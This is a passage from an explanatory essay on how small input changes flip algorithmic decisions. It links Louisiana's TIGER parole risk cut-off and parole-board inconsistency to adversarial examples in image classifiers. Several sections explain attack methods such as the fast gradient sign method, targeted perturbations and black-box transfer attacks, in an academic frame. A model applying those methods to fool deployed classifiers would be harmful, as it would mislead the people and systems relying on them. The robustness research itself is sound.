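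Nordyke told ProPublica that the tool was originally meant to direct addiction counseling, therapy and job training to the people most likely to return to prison. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency that helped fund the work, recorded a plan to give services to 1,000 people at moderate to high risk. Under that plan, someone wrongly rated moderate risk would have attended a class they did not need. The same mistake now keeps a person in prison, so a cut-off that suited the original purpose may be far too strict for parole decisions.

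Prison officials told Alexander that nothing he did could change his score. If that is right, his margin is infinite for changes within his control, yet one wrong entry about an old revocation could still move the score. This stability is a defect if good conduct and treatment lower the risk of reoffending. The board's rules describe the assessment as having both static and dynamic parts, so some inputs may change over time, but ProPublica found none that reflect what prisoners do to rehabilitate themselves.

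### A gentle score with a sharp cut-off

TIGER itself may be quite smooth. LSU describes using logistic regression to develop its newer versions for men and women, and logistic regression has the same form as the linear model for prisoners A and B. LSU does not give TIGER's weights in its account, but the Georgia State Board of Pardons and Paroles publishes weights for a comparable score. For men, each earlier felony arrest adds 0.093, each earlier misdemeanor arrest adds 0.052, and each year of age at admission subtracts 0.049. A man who entered prison at 40 with six felony arrests therefore scores almost the same as one who entered at 38 with five.

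Suppose such a score converts to a probability in the usual way, and a man with five felony arrests has a 40 percent chance of reoffending. An otherwise identical man with six arrests would have about a 42 percent chance. A board member who saw both figures would probably treat the men alike. But if the state set the boundary between low and moderate risk at 41 percent, the man with five arrests would get a hearing and the man with six would not. As with the toy models, shrinking every weight and the cut-off score in proportion would change nobody's eligibility.

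Crossing the cut-off makes a prisoner ineligible for a parole hearing, but a hearing does not guarantee release. The board granted parole in 29 percent of the cases it heard in 2025. If prisoners just below the cut-off receive parole at about the same rate, crossing it reduces their chance from about 29 percent to zero.

### How many people it affects

About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings when ProPublica reported on the law, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between August 1 and December 13, 2024. These figures don't show how many of the 13,000 would get a low rating if one entry changed, and many may be far above the cut-off.

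Parole has since become much rarer. The figures below come from the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Louisiana's Justice Reinvestment Reforms 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026) for years up to 2024, and from the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) for 2025.

| Year | Parole hearings | Share granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,682 | 44% |
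| 2022 | 995 | 47% |
| 2023 | 763 | 50% |
| 2024 | 340 | 20% |
| 2025 | 391 | 29% |

The board paroled 858 people in the two years before Landry took office and 185 in the two years after, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026).

The risk rule explains only part of this decline. Adding 70 cancelled hearings to the 2024 total would bring it to 410, still far below 763, though that leaves out people who never applied because they knew their score. The board also points to the growing share of prisoners with violent convictions. That may explain some of the decline since 2012, but not the sudden drop in 2024, when the share fell slightly, from 63.7 to 62.9 percent, according to the corrections department.

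The grant rate fell too, which is surprising if the rule screened out the riskiest applicants. Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members, and the unanimity requirement could have a large effect by itself. If each member of a three-person panel independently votes for release half the time, the panel grants parole in 50 percent of cases under majority rule and 12.5 percent under unanimity. Real votes are not independent, and some prisoners already needed a unanimous vote, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

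Many people whom the rule bars from parole will leave prison early anyway. Of the 12,822 people who left Louisiana's prisons in 2024, 11,268 left on "good time", a sentence reduction that the law grants for good behavior, and only 120 left on parole granted at the board's discretion. The board has started to review people whose scores bar them from a hearing but who are due for good-time release, to set conditions for their supervision, but it cannot consider whether they are ready to leave.

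### When the board could overrule the score

Louisiana began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018, but for the next six years a moderate rating did not prevent a hearing. Alonzo Allen had the same score as Alexander and a similar criminal history when he appeared before the board in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug and gun offenses. His parole had been revoked twice, and he had been written up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and two dollars' worth of sugar. His warden praised his work on his addictions and noted that he kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked whether TIGER might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release Allen, and nearly four years later he was driving a truck full time and had not violated his parole.

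Allen's success does not show that boards usually improve on the score when they overrule it, because a fair test would also count the people the board released despite their rating who then committed crimes. But the hearing gave the board information that TIGER lacked, and when a score is only advisory, a small difference in it need not change the outcome much.

An advisory score can also have very different effects depending on who reads it. Former members told ProPublica that some colleagues had refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high rating even before the law required it. Tony Marabella, a retired judge who served on the board for four years, gave more weight to discipline, programs and the views of wardens and victims. If two of the seven members always refused moderate-risk prisoners, a panel of three drawn at random would include at least one of those two 71 percent of the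 time. When the vote had to be unanimous, one refusal was enough to deny parole, so the draw of the panel could have mattered more than anything these prisoners said.

The board's published rules still describe the risk score as advisory. The version that the legal publisher Justia carried in September 2024 lists it as one of eight factors for a panel to consider, along with the crime, the prisoner's conduct and plans for life after release. Panels can still weigh the score that way, but only for prisoners whose rating has already made them eligible.

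### Israeli judges and the lunch break

The best-known evidence that human parole decisions are arbitrary comes from Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings, most of them on parole requests, that eight experienced judges made over 50 days. A late-morning snack and a lunch break divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 percent after each break. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and access to a rehabilitation program. They suggested that judges who have made many decisions in a row fall back on the easiest answer, which is to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged.

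If the breaks caused the swing, two people with identical files could have had very different chances because of their places in the queue. That would be a more severe failure of run-to-run stability than any scoresheet could produce.

But the researchers did not randomize the order of the cases. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break. Within each prison's group, prisoners without lawyers usually came last. They won about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. This order would make the success rate fall even if the judges never tired, but only from about 35 to 15 percent, much less than the fall Danziger and colleagues found. In a 2011 reply, Danziger and colleagues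 reported that the decline persisted after they accounted for legal representation.

Andreas Glöckner questioned the size of the effect in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). In the original data, favorable rulings took about 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones about 5.2. A judge with six minutes left before lunch might therefore take the next case if it looks like a quick refusal, but break early if it looks like a possible release. Refusals would then collect at the end of sessions and releases at the beginning, even if hunger had no effect. Glöckner's simulations showed that this kind of planning could produce a substantial decline in favorable rulings over a session. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of the breaks, though he did not rule out a smaller one. The original study is therefore weak evidence that meal breaks largely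 determine who is released.

### New York's board against a risk model

In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) trained a model on 4,168 men whom New York's parole board released between 2012 and 2015. The model combined several prediction methods and used 91 variables, including age, sentence and arrest history, to estimate each man's chance of arrest within three years. They then ranked everyone who had a hearing by predicted risk. They estimate that if the board had released the lowest-risk men first, it could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the rate of arrests, whether for any offense or for violent felonies, while also eliminating racial disparities in release.

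Nobody knows what the men who stayed in prison would have done outside, and the board may have seen signs in an interview that a man was more dangerous than his record suggested. Laqueur and Copus checked the model on 6,784 men who were denied parole and later released when their sentences expired. It predicted their overall arrests accurately but slightly underestimated their arrests for violent crimes. Even if the men denied parole were twice as risky as predicted, the board could have doubled releases.

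A board can agree poorly with a risk model and still be consistent. For example, a board that refused every murderer, regardless of age or record, would do badly on this measure but be perfectly predictable. New York law also lets the board consider more than risk, and Laqueur and Copus acknowledge that their study is partly an assessment of that law. They cite a review of 168 hearing transcripts in which most of the refused prisoners had low scores on COMPAS, an advisory risk tool, and the board refused them because of their original crimes.

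Two of their other results concern consistency more directly. The board's release rate rose from an average of 20 percent in 2012–2015 to 31 percent in 2017, and Laqueur and Copus treat the increase as unrelated to the prisoners themselves. If so, a man with the same file had a noticeably better chance of release in 2017 than a few years earlier. They also found that men whom the board had refused were released at their next hearing, two years later, at least as often as the model of the board's decisions predicted. If the board had refused them for some lasting reason missing from the records, they should have been released less often than predicted. At least some of the refusals seem to have depended on something temporary, although two more years in prison may also have helped the men's cases.

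### What a fixed rule makes consistent

A fixed rule is attractive because human boards are inconsistent. TIGER's rating does not depend on the time of day, the members of the panel or the prisoner's nerves, and two people with the same entries get the same rating. But Louisiana kept its board and applied the rule before the board hears a case. Men at the state penitentiary at Angola still talk about how a missed answer or a moment's hesitation can lead to denial, and some of them have created a class to prepare for hearings, according to The Lens' *Hearing at Loyola gives a rare look 'behind the curtain'* (2026). The rule guarantees refusal for prisoners with moderate or high ratings. The others still depend on a panel, and any one of its members can now refuse them.

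A fixed rule also produces the same error each time it is applied to the same inputs. Suppose a prisoner who deserves release has a 30 percent chance at each parole board hearing, independently of the others. Over three hearings, the chance that the board grants release at least once is 66 percent. A prisoner whom the score wrongly rates as moderate risk has no chance at any of them unless someone changes the inputs, the weights or the cut-off. Repeated hearings also give prisoners who ought to stay in prison more chances of release, which is a reason to improve the hearings but doesn't justify treating a score as if it were never wrong.

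The legislature could have chosen how much a prisoner loses by crossing the cut-off, though its defenders can fairly answer that every rule has a boundary. Under the earlier law, a prisoner just over the line needed three votes instead of two and could still ask the panel, as Allen did, to consider whether the score was wrong. Lawmakers could also have kept the bar on hearings for prisoners with high ratings and sent cases near the line to the board, as some classifiers return no decision when a case is too close. Either arrangement would have kept some of the inconsistency of human judgement, but a single old arrest would not have been enough to rule out a hearing.

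## An image classifier that turns a peacock into a scorpion

Neural networks that classify photographs can fail for no visible reason, whereas a prisoner whose file shows four criminal history points instead of three can see which entry changed the total. In their survey of instability results, Bastounis and colleagues start with a photograph of a peacock that SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network, labels correctly. An algorithm with access to the network's weights alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and SqueezeNet labels the altered photograph a scorpion. Two other alterations, just as hard to see, change the label to Rottweiler and to toaster.

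SqueezeNet learned from more than a million photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object categories, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. The researchers report that experiments suggest the same weakness in every convolutional network (the usual design for images, which scans a picture with small filters) and on almost any image. Unlike Prisoner A, whose ratings were borderline, the peacock would not strike anyone as a borderline scorpion, yet its margin, the distance to the nearest image with a different label, is tiny.

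### From the discovery to current benchmarks

Szegedy and colleagues first documented the effect systematically in 2013, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). They also found that altered images that fooled one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data. An accident of one network's training would not carry over to the others, so researchers looked for a cause that the networks share. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that a network responds to small changes almost as a weighted sum would, even though the network as a whole is not linear.

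Researchers measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attack may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. A pixel value is the brightness of one color at one point, on a scale with 255 steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the usual limit is 8 steps. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that one ordinary network labels 94.78 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 0 percent under attack.

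Networks trained on deliberately altered images do much better. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each benchmark next to the best ordinary model on the same images without any attack.

| Benchmark | Allowed change per value | Robust model, no attack | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
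|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Even the most robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard therefore gets about 38 percent of images wrong under attack. The true figure may be higher, because an attack can miss harmful changes that exist. The newest model listed dates from 2024, so someone may have built a more robust one since.

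The last column overstates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary models have different designs and some were trained on far more data. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 points on the easiest benchmark to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Among exact matches, the loss was 4 to 14 points. A few robust models outscored their counterparts by less than half a point. The loss has also shrunk over time, as the average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unaltered images rose from 62.6 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those published in 2024.

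### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is easiest to follow for a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone may change each of n inputs by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, each by the full ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

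change in score = n × ε × average size of the weights

For prisoner A under the linear model, two inputs had weights of 8, and a change of 0.005 in each moved the score by 2 × 0.005 × 8 = 0.08, exactly the distance to the cut-off. ImageNet pictures are commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colors, which makes 150,528 inputs. If each input moves by a single brightness step, or 1/255 of the range, nobody could see the difference in the picture, but n × ε is about 590. With an average weight of only 0.01, the score changes by 5.9, enough to take a probability from 0.05 to 0.95.

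This calculation assumes that the average weight stays the same as the number of inputs grows, which may not happen. Suppose the inputs have a typical size of about 1 and vary in sign, so that their contributions to the score mostly cancel. The score is then typically about √n times the average weight, so training must keep the weights to about 1/√n for the score to stay near 1. The most damaging change then moves the score by √n × ε instead of n × ε. For the same photograph, that is 388/255, or about 1.5, which is still larger than a typical score.

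Over a small enough distance, a real network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, as nearly every smooth function does, with the gradient in place of the weights. The toy network from the parole example was exactly linear throughout its steep band. An attacker can compute the gradient quickly, because training a network already requires almost the same calculation. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes how the network's error depends on each pixel value and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error.

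Turning a peacock into a scorpion takes one more step, since the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The network computes a score for each class, so the attacker follows the difference between the gradients of the scorpion score and the peacock score. If both scores were linear near the photograph, the smallest change that makes them equal would have a size of

(peacock score − scorpion score) / size of the difference between the two gradients

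where the partner norm measures the gradients, as in the margin formula for prisoner A. Attackers usually repeat the calculation over many small steps, because the gradients change along the way. Someone without access to the weights can estimate the gradients by submitting slightly different images, or can attack a substitute network and rely on the same alteration working on the original.

### How layers multiply the slope

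A weighted sum has only one set of weights, while SqueezeNet passes each image through 18 layers. Bastounis and colleagues bound the steepest slope of a network with m layers of weights by

slope ≤ K^m × ‖W1‖ × ‖W2‖ × … × ‖Wm‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch a change in its input. K is the steepest slope of the activation function that follows each layer, which is 1 for ReLU and 1/4 for the logistic function.

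With ReLU, the bound on the slope grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. If each of 18 layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.1, the bound is about 5.6. At a factor of 1.5 it is about 1,480, and at 2 it is 262,144. Modest stretching in each layer could therefore produce a huge slope overall. But the bound is only an upper limit, and in the two-layer parole network it is already twice the true slope, so a large bound allows for instability but does not prove it. A small slope does not guarantee stability either, because rescaling a score changes its slope without changing any labels.

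### Crowding near the boundary

Neither mechanism explains why a typical photograph is so close to a boundary. One proposed reason is purely geometric. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate it with points scattered evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The correct rule puts a point in class A if its first coordinate, x1, is positive and in class B if it is negative, so the boundary is the equator.

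The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each square has an average of 1/n. Markov's inequality states that a quantity which is never negative reaches a value a or more with a probability of at most its average divided by a. Applied to x1², this gives

P(x1² ≥ a) ≤ 1/(na)

Setting a = 1/√n turns this into

P(|x1| ≥ 1/n^(1/4)) ≤ 1/√n

In 150,528 dimensions, at least 99.7 percent of the points lie within 0.051 of the plane of the equator. The typical height above or below that plane is about 1/√n, or 0.0026. In three dimensions it is 0.58, so most places on a globe are well away from the equator.

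The sphere explains how margins can be small without any fault in the classifier, so it doesn't quite explain the peacock. A point that crosses the equator really does change class, whereas the altered photograph still shows a peacock. Gilmer and colleagues came closer in 2018 by asking a classifier to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point was on. If the classifier gets even a small fixed fraction of a sphere wrong, an average point on that sphere is only about 1/√n from a point it gets wrong.

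Shafahi and colleagues proved a more general version in 2019, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine closely. It covers any classifier whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the possible inputs. The probability that a random member of the class is either already misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of a different answer is at least

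1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the greatest density of the class, a measure of how tightly its members cluster. If ten classes each fill their own tenth of the space evenly, U is 10, and with ε = 1 the formula gives 93 percent. A change of length 1 sounds large, but spread over 150,528 pixel values it comes to 0.0026 each, less than one brightness step.

The weak point is U, because photographs of peacocks fill less than a tenth of all possible pixel patterns, nearly all of which look like static. If the images in each class used only half the range of every pixel value, U would be 2 to the power 150,528, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until the typical change per value reached nearly half the full range of brightness.

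Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which varied the number of pixels but kept the subject of each picture the same. As resolution increased, attacks needed less distortion, even against robust networks, as the geometric theories predict. But the photographs in each class also occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space of possible images, which violates the assumption behind the prediction. The researchers conclude that high dimension matters but leave open whether it acts through geometry and the distribution of the data or through the design of the networks. They also found that aiming for a particular wrong label took only a little more distortion than settling for any wrong label, so an attack can change "peacock" to "toaster" about as easily as to another bird. The extra distortion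 needed for a particular label fell as resolution rose.

Desmond Higham (2023) argues in *Can We Rely on AI?* that a designer can avoid results of this kind by building a system that breaks one of their assumptions. Natural images may vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and in a system that worked only with those directions, points would crowd much less around the equator. By the measures that Salvatore and colleagues use, photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. On a unit sphere in 20 dimensions, a point's typical height above the equator is 0.22, so there is little crowding.

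### Why random noise rarely finds the problem

Adding random noise to images and counting how often the label changes is a nearly useless way to test a classifier. If a score is linear in its n inputs, with weights w, the most damaging change of length ε moves it by ε‖w‖. A random change of the same length has, on average, only 1/n of its squared length along w, so it typically moves the score by about ε‖w‖/√n. Random noise must therefore be about √n times as long as a worst-case change to have the same effect, or about 388 times as long for an image with 150,528 inputs.

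Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, attacked ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and found that 94.2 percent of the images were vulnerable. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, each up to ten times the size of the smallest successful attack. Only 2.5 percent of those images changed label even once. Testing with random noise alone would have missed the vulnerability of the other 97.5 percent.

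The researchers repeated the test on networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes, where an image has 3,072 inputs and √n is 55. When the noise was twice as long as the attack, it changed the label of 0.17 percent of the vulnerable test images. At five times the length it changed 2.6 percent, and at ten times it changed 40.6 percent. If the boundaries were flat, 2,000 tries with noise at ten times the length would have had about a 3 in 100,000 chance of changing a label. Either real boundaries curve towards the images or the attacks missed some smaller changes that would have worked. The √n rule therefore makes noise seem more harmless than it is, but a tester using noise twice as long as the attack would still have missed almost every vulnerable image.

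The gap also depends on the image being some distance from the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which the typical distance shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, and the probability that random noise changes a label does not fade. A noise test would expose the problem there. To be accurate, a classifier must keep most images at least a little way from the boundary, and that is enough for random tests to miss the instability. Training on noisy images left networks on CIFAR-10 about as vulnerable as before and made them considerably less accurate.

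### Patterns that predict well but break easily

The explanations above attribute the wrong answer to steepness or crowding. Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that it comes instead from real patterns the network has learned. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarizes their account: networks rely partly on non-robust features, which predict the right label on ordinary images but which small changes disrupt.

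Suppose that each of 10,000 pixel values averages 0.05 in photographs of cats and −0.05 in photographs of dogs, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel identifies the animal correctly only 52 percent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is wrong about once in 3.5 million photographs. But lowering every value in a cat photograph by 0.1, a tenth of a pixel's standard deviation, moves the average to about −0.05, which is typical of a dog. Now suppose that the shape of the ears identifies the animal 95 percent of the time and that only a large change to the picture can disguise it. A classifier that uses the ears is less accurate on unaltered photographs than one that uses the pixel average, but it stays about 95 percent accurate under small changes that make the other almost always wrong.

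The pattern the pixel classifier uses is real but easy to fake, so the most accurate rule in this example is also unstable. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that such a trade-off between accuracy and stability is unavoidable for a particular artificial distribution of data. It is less clear whether it is unavoidable for natural images. Bunzel's comparisons show that more stable classifiers are less accurate on average, but the gap has been shrinking, and part of what remains may be due to training methods that researchers can still improve.

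The theory of fragile patterns also explains why an attack on one network works on others, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that the theory does not directly address altered images that neither add nor remove a fragile pattern, and notes that several earlier studies also doubted whether fragile patterns are the whole explanation.

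Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in superposition, which means packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that a change meant for one feature also affects others. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only whether training for robustness reduced superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes instability comes mainly from the artificial networks. The 2026 paper on superposition connects the two theories. When a network trains on attacked images, it drops fragile features and packs the remaining ones less tightly because there are fewer to store. In synthetic data where the researchers knew which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly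 those.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the range of images a network assigns to a class. They started from random static and adjusted it until the network was more than 90 percent confident that it showed, say, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs. If the images a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, then any photograph of a dog or a truck must be close to one of them. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, but even the most robust assigned vastly more images to a class than a person would.

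The method itself may produce part of the correlation. Random static already varies in every dimension, and an unstable network needs only a slight adjustment to classify it as a cat, so the accepted images are still almost entirely static. A robust network needs a larger adjustment, which leaves less of the static. The experiment still establishes that ordinary networks assign high confidence to images in which people see nothing, which fits poorly with any theory in which only a few vulnerable directions cause the instability.

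### What the theorems prove

Although many networks are unstable, Liu and Hansen prove that a network can be both stable and accurate. Their first theorem applies to any classification rule on a closed and bounded domain, such as ratings or pixel values between 0 and 1. For any distance ε, however small, some network with a single middle layer agrees with the rule at every point more than ε from the rule's boundary. They also prove that a network can match the rule everywhere except on a set of negligible size, with a class stability at most slightly below the rule's.

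The middle layer may have to be enormous, and the theorems do not provide a way to find its weights from examples. Liu and Hansen call finding them an open problem. The usual way to look for such a network is to fix the architecture, meaning the number and width of the layers, and then let training choose the weights. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that this method can fail.

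A simplified version of their construction uses 100 cases with two inputs each. The first input runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and the correct label alternates between "release" and "deny" from one case to the next. The second input is irrelevant to the correct label, but in these data it happens to be 0.0001 for every "deny" and 0 for every "release".

Suppose the architecture has one middle layer with five ReLU units. As the first input increases, each unit can bend the score once, so the score has at most six straight pieces and can cross the threshold at most six times. The labels change 99 times, so a network that used only the first input would get at least 47 of the 100 cases wrong. The same architecture can get every case right by using the second input, with a score such as 10,000 × x2 − 0.5, but changing that input by 0.0001 then reverses any of its decisions. A wider network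 with about 100 units could follow the alternating labels along the first input. Its margins would be about 0.005, a hundred times the smaller network's 0.00005.

The theorem generalizes this example. For certain classification rules and data distributions, some network of the chosen architecture labels all the training and test data correctly. But every network of that architecture mislabels some data points after a tiny change to at most two input values, and the same change works for all of these points. A network with a different architecture is both accurate and stable on the same data. Methods that keep the architecture fixed therefore can't solve the problem for these data, however they choose the weights. Collecting more data can make it worse, because the network has to cover more alternations with the same number of bends. The construction also supports Ilyas and colleagues, since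 the accurate but unstable network relies on a pattern that predicts the label perfectly but is destroyed by a tiny change.

How much this has to do with SqueezeNet is open to doubt. Bungert, Higham and Thesing (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of artificial intelligence*, describe the training set as specially constructed, and no one has shown that photographs contain anything like its alternating labels. The theorem also needs a great deal of data. To guarantee q unstable points, the number of cases must be at least a constant times

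[q × (N1 + 1) × (N2 + 1) × …]^1.5

where N1, N2 and so on are the widths of the middle layers. Even for q = 1, three middle layers of 100 units each would require about a billion cases, multiplied by a constant whose value the theorem does not give. ImageNet has a little over a million photographs, and practical image networks are much larger than this one.

In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) show that, for another family of constructed data, networks of the same architecture can be perfectly accurate and either stable or unstable, so the architecture need not be the cause of instability. Small changes reverse the unstable networks' answers on nearly half of the data, yet the weights of a stable and an unstable network can be almost identical. Training that only counts errors on the data cannot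 distinguish the two. The vulnerable data lie at the corners of the unstable network's boundary, where even a tiny random change reverses the answer with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2^n, n being the number of inputs. Testing for stability during training might work here, but the number of changes to check grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

von Berg and colleagues reach a conclusion about size that depends less on trick data. They prove that if a classifier with about as many parameters (adjustable weights) as training cases fits those cases almost perfectly, it must have low class stability. High stability together with a near-perfect fit requires on the order of n × d parameters, where n is now the number of cases and d the number of inputs. For a million photographs with 150,528 pixel values, that would be about 150 billion. In their experiments on handwritten digits and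 CIFAR-10, wider networks were indeed more stable.

The result assumes that the inputs spread out much like points on a sphere. A similar assumption failed for real photographs in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' tests. If the data vary in only 20 dimensions, d may be closer to 20. The theorem also applies only when the classifier fits its training data better than any classifier of its kind could fit new cases, which means it has memorized some of the noise in the labels. The theorem doesn't cover a model that makes about as many errors on its training cases as on new ones.

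### From 150,528 pixel values to 137 answers

A parole questionnaire has far fewer inputs than a photograph, which weakens several of the mechanisms. COMPAS has up to 137 items, so √n, where n is the number of inputs, is at most 11.7, compared with 388 for the image. If weights are scaled to keep typical scores near 1, changing each pixel value by 1/255 of its range could move an image score by about 1.5. Moving a questionnaire score as far would require every answer to shift by 13 percent of its range in the most damaging direction, and a yes-or-no answer cannot shift by 13 percent. The violent score depends on at most 26 items, which reduces √n to 5.1.

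Random testing also works much better on a questionnaire than on a photograph. If the boundary is flat, a random change five times as long as the margin has about a 1 percent chance of reversing a decision based on 137 inputs, so a few hundred tries would almost certainly find a reversal. With a photograph's 150,528 inputs, the chance is too small for any practical number of tries. A tester could do better still on the questionnaire by trying every change to one or two answers. For 137 yes-or-no answers, there are 137 ways to change one and 9,316 ways to change two, and a computer can run them all in moments. For a photograph, the pairs of pixel values alone number more than 11 billion.

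However, random noise changes every input slightly, while a clerk who makes an honest mistake usually gets one entry badly wrong. If a few items carry most of the weight, as criminal history does in PATTERN, one such error can change the score nearly as much as the worst combination of small ones. The comparison between 388 and 11.7 therefore suggests that the hidden kind of instability is less likely in parole tools, but we can learn little from it about the ordinary kind that comes from one heavily weighted answer.

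A network with few inputs can also be steep. The toy parole network had two, and its probability rose from 0.31 to 0.69 over two rating points. The theorem about fixed architectures also holds for two or more inputs, and it requires less data when the network is small. A single middle layer of ten units requires only about 36 cases multiplied by the unknown constant, and Louisiana had records on more than 100,000 people. It is still unclear whether the data resemble the construction. A prison archive could easily contain a field that, like the second input, predicts reoffending only because of how staff filled in the forms. If a network relied on that field, a change in office practice could reverse decisions about people whose conduct was the same.

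Under von Berg and colleagues' theorem, a similar network would be unavoidably unstable only if it fit the archive almost perfectly. With 100,000 people and 137 answers each, a network would need on the order of 14 million parameters to combine that fit with high stability. But reoffending depends on much that no file records, so a near-perfect fit would suggest that the network had memorized individual cases. The developers of a parole model therefore have good reason to accept errors on its training data, and if they do, the theorem does not apply.

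The hardest difference to deal with is that nobody can tell the right answer from a prisoner's file. When SqueezeNet labels a peacock a scorpion, anyone can see that the label is wrong. If a network grants one man parole and denies it to another whose file differs by a single minor infraction, the reviewer can see that the decisions differ but not whether either is wrong, or which one. Nobody can observe what the man who stays in prison would have done outside, as with the men New York's board refused.

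## Neural networks trained on criminal records

The parole scores described so far are weighted sums or similar formulas, not neural networks. A parole authority could still be using a neural network that its vendor keeps secret. Michigan's December 2026 pilot concerns prison security levels, not parole.

Pennsylvania's parole board began using forecasts from a random forest, a method further removed from the weighted sum. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts a file with a series of questions, such as whether the person has more than three prior arrests. In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism* (2017), Richard Berk found that the forecasts had no apparent effect on the board's overall release rate but changed which prisoners it released. On balance, the evidence suggested that rearrests fell for both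 violent and nonviolent crimes.

A forest's output changes in steps. Suppose 60 of 500 trees switch from "no rearrest" to "rearrest" when a prisoner's count of prior arrests goes from three to four. The share of trees that predict a rearrest then rises by 12 percentage points, and a fifth arrest may not change it. The gradient is zero between the steps and infinite at them, so a small gradient is not evidence that a forest is stable.

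Authorities may have little to gain from switching to a network. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, cite earlier research in which a logistic regression with two inputs matched COMPAS's overall accuracy of roughly 65 percent. They also cite a study in which simple models, some short enough to fit on one page, were as accurate as much more complex ones on pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky. Experiments on networks therefore mainly provide evidence about what would happen if a parole authority adopted one.

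### What counts as a small change to a file

A prison file mixes ages, counts, dates and yes-or-no answers, so a single limit on the size of a change means something different for each field. Images don't have this problem because every input is a brightness value on the same scale. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) propose seven properties that a hard-to-notice change should have. It should keep the record close to the original, alter few fields, leave the record looking like others in the data, and avoid large shifts in fields that normally vary little. It should also leave fixed facts unchanged, produce no impossible values and preserve the relations between fields.

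Yes-or-no answers and categories are the hardest inputs to test. Modellers usually give each category its own field, set to 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest valid change from one category to another therefore flips two fields, which is a Euclidean distance of √2, or about 1.41. An attack that can move each field by at most 0.3 can never change a category or a yes-or-no answer, so it tests only the numeric fields, even if one yes-or-no answer carries more weight than all of them.

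He and colleagues mention Gower's distance as an alternative. It treats a changed category as a difference of 1 and a changed number as a fraction of that field's range, then averages the differences over all fields. Changing "no history of violence" to "history of violence" is therefore as large a change as raising a prisoner's age from that of the youngest prisoner to that of the oldest. Whether or not this is sensible, the method makes the comparison explicit.

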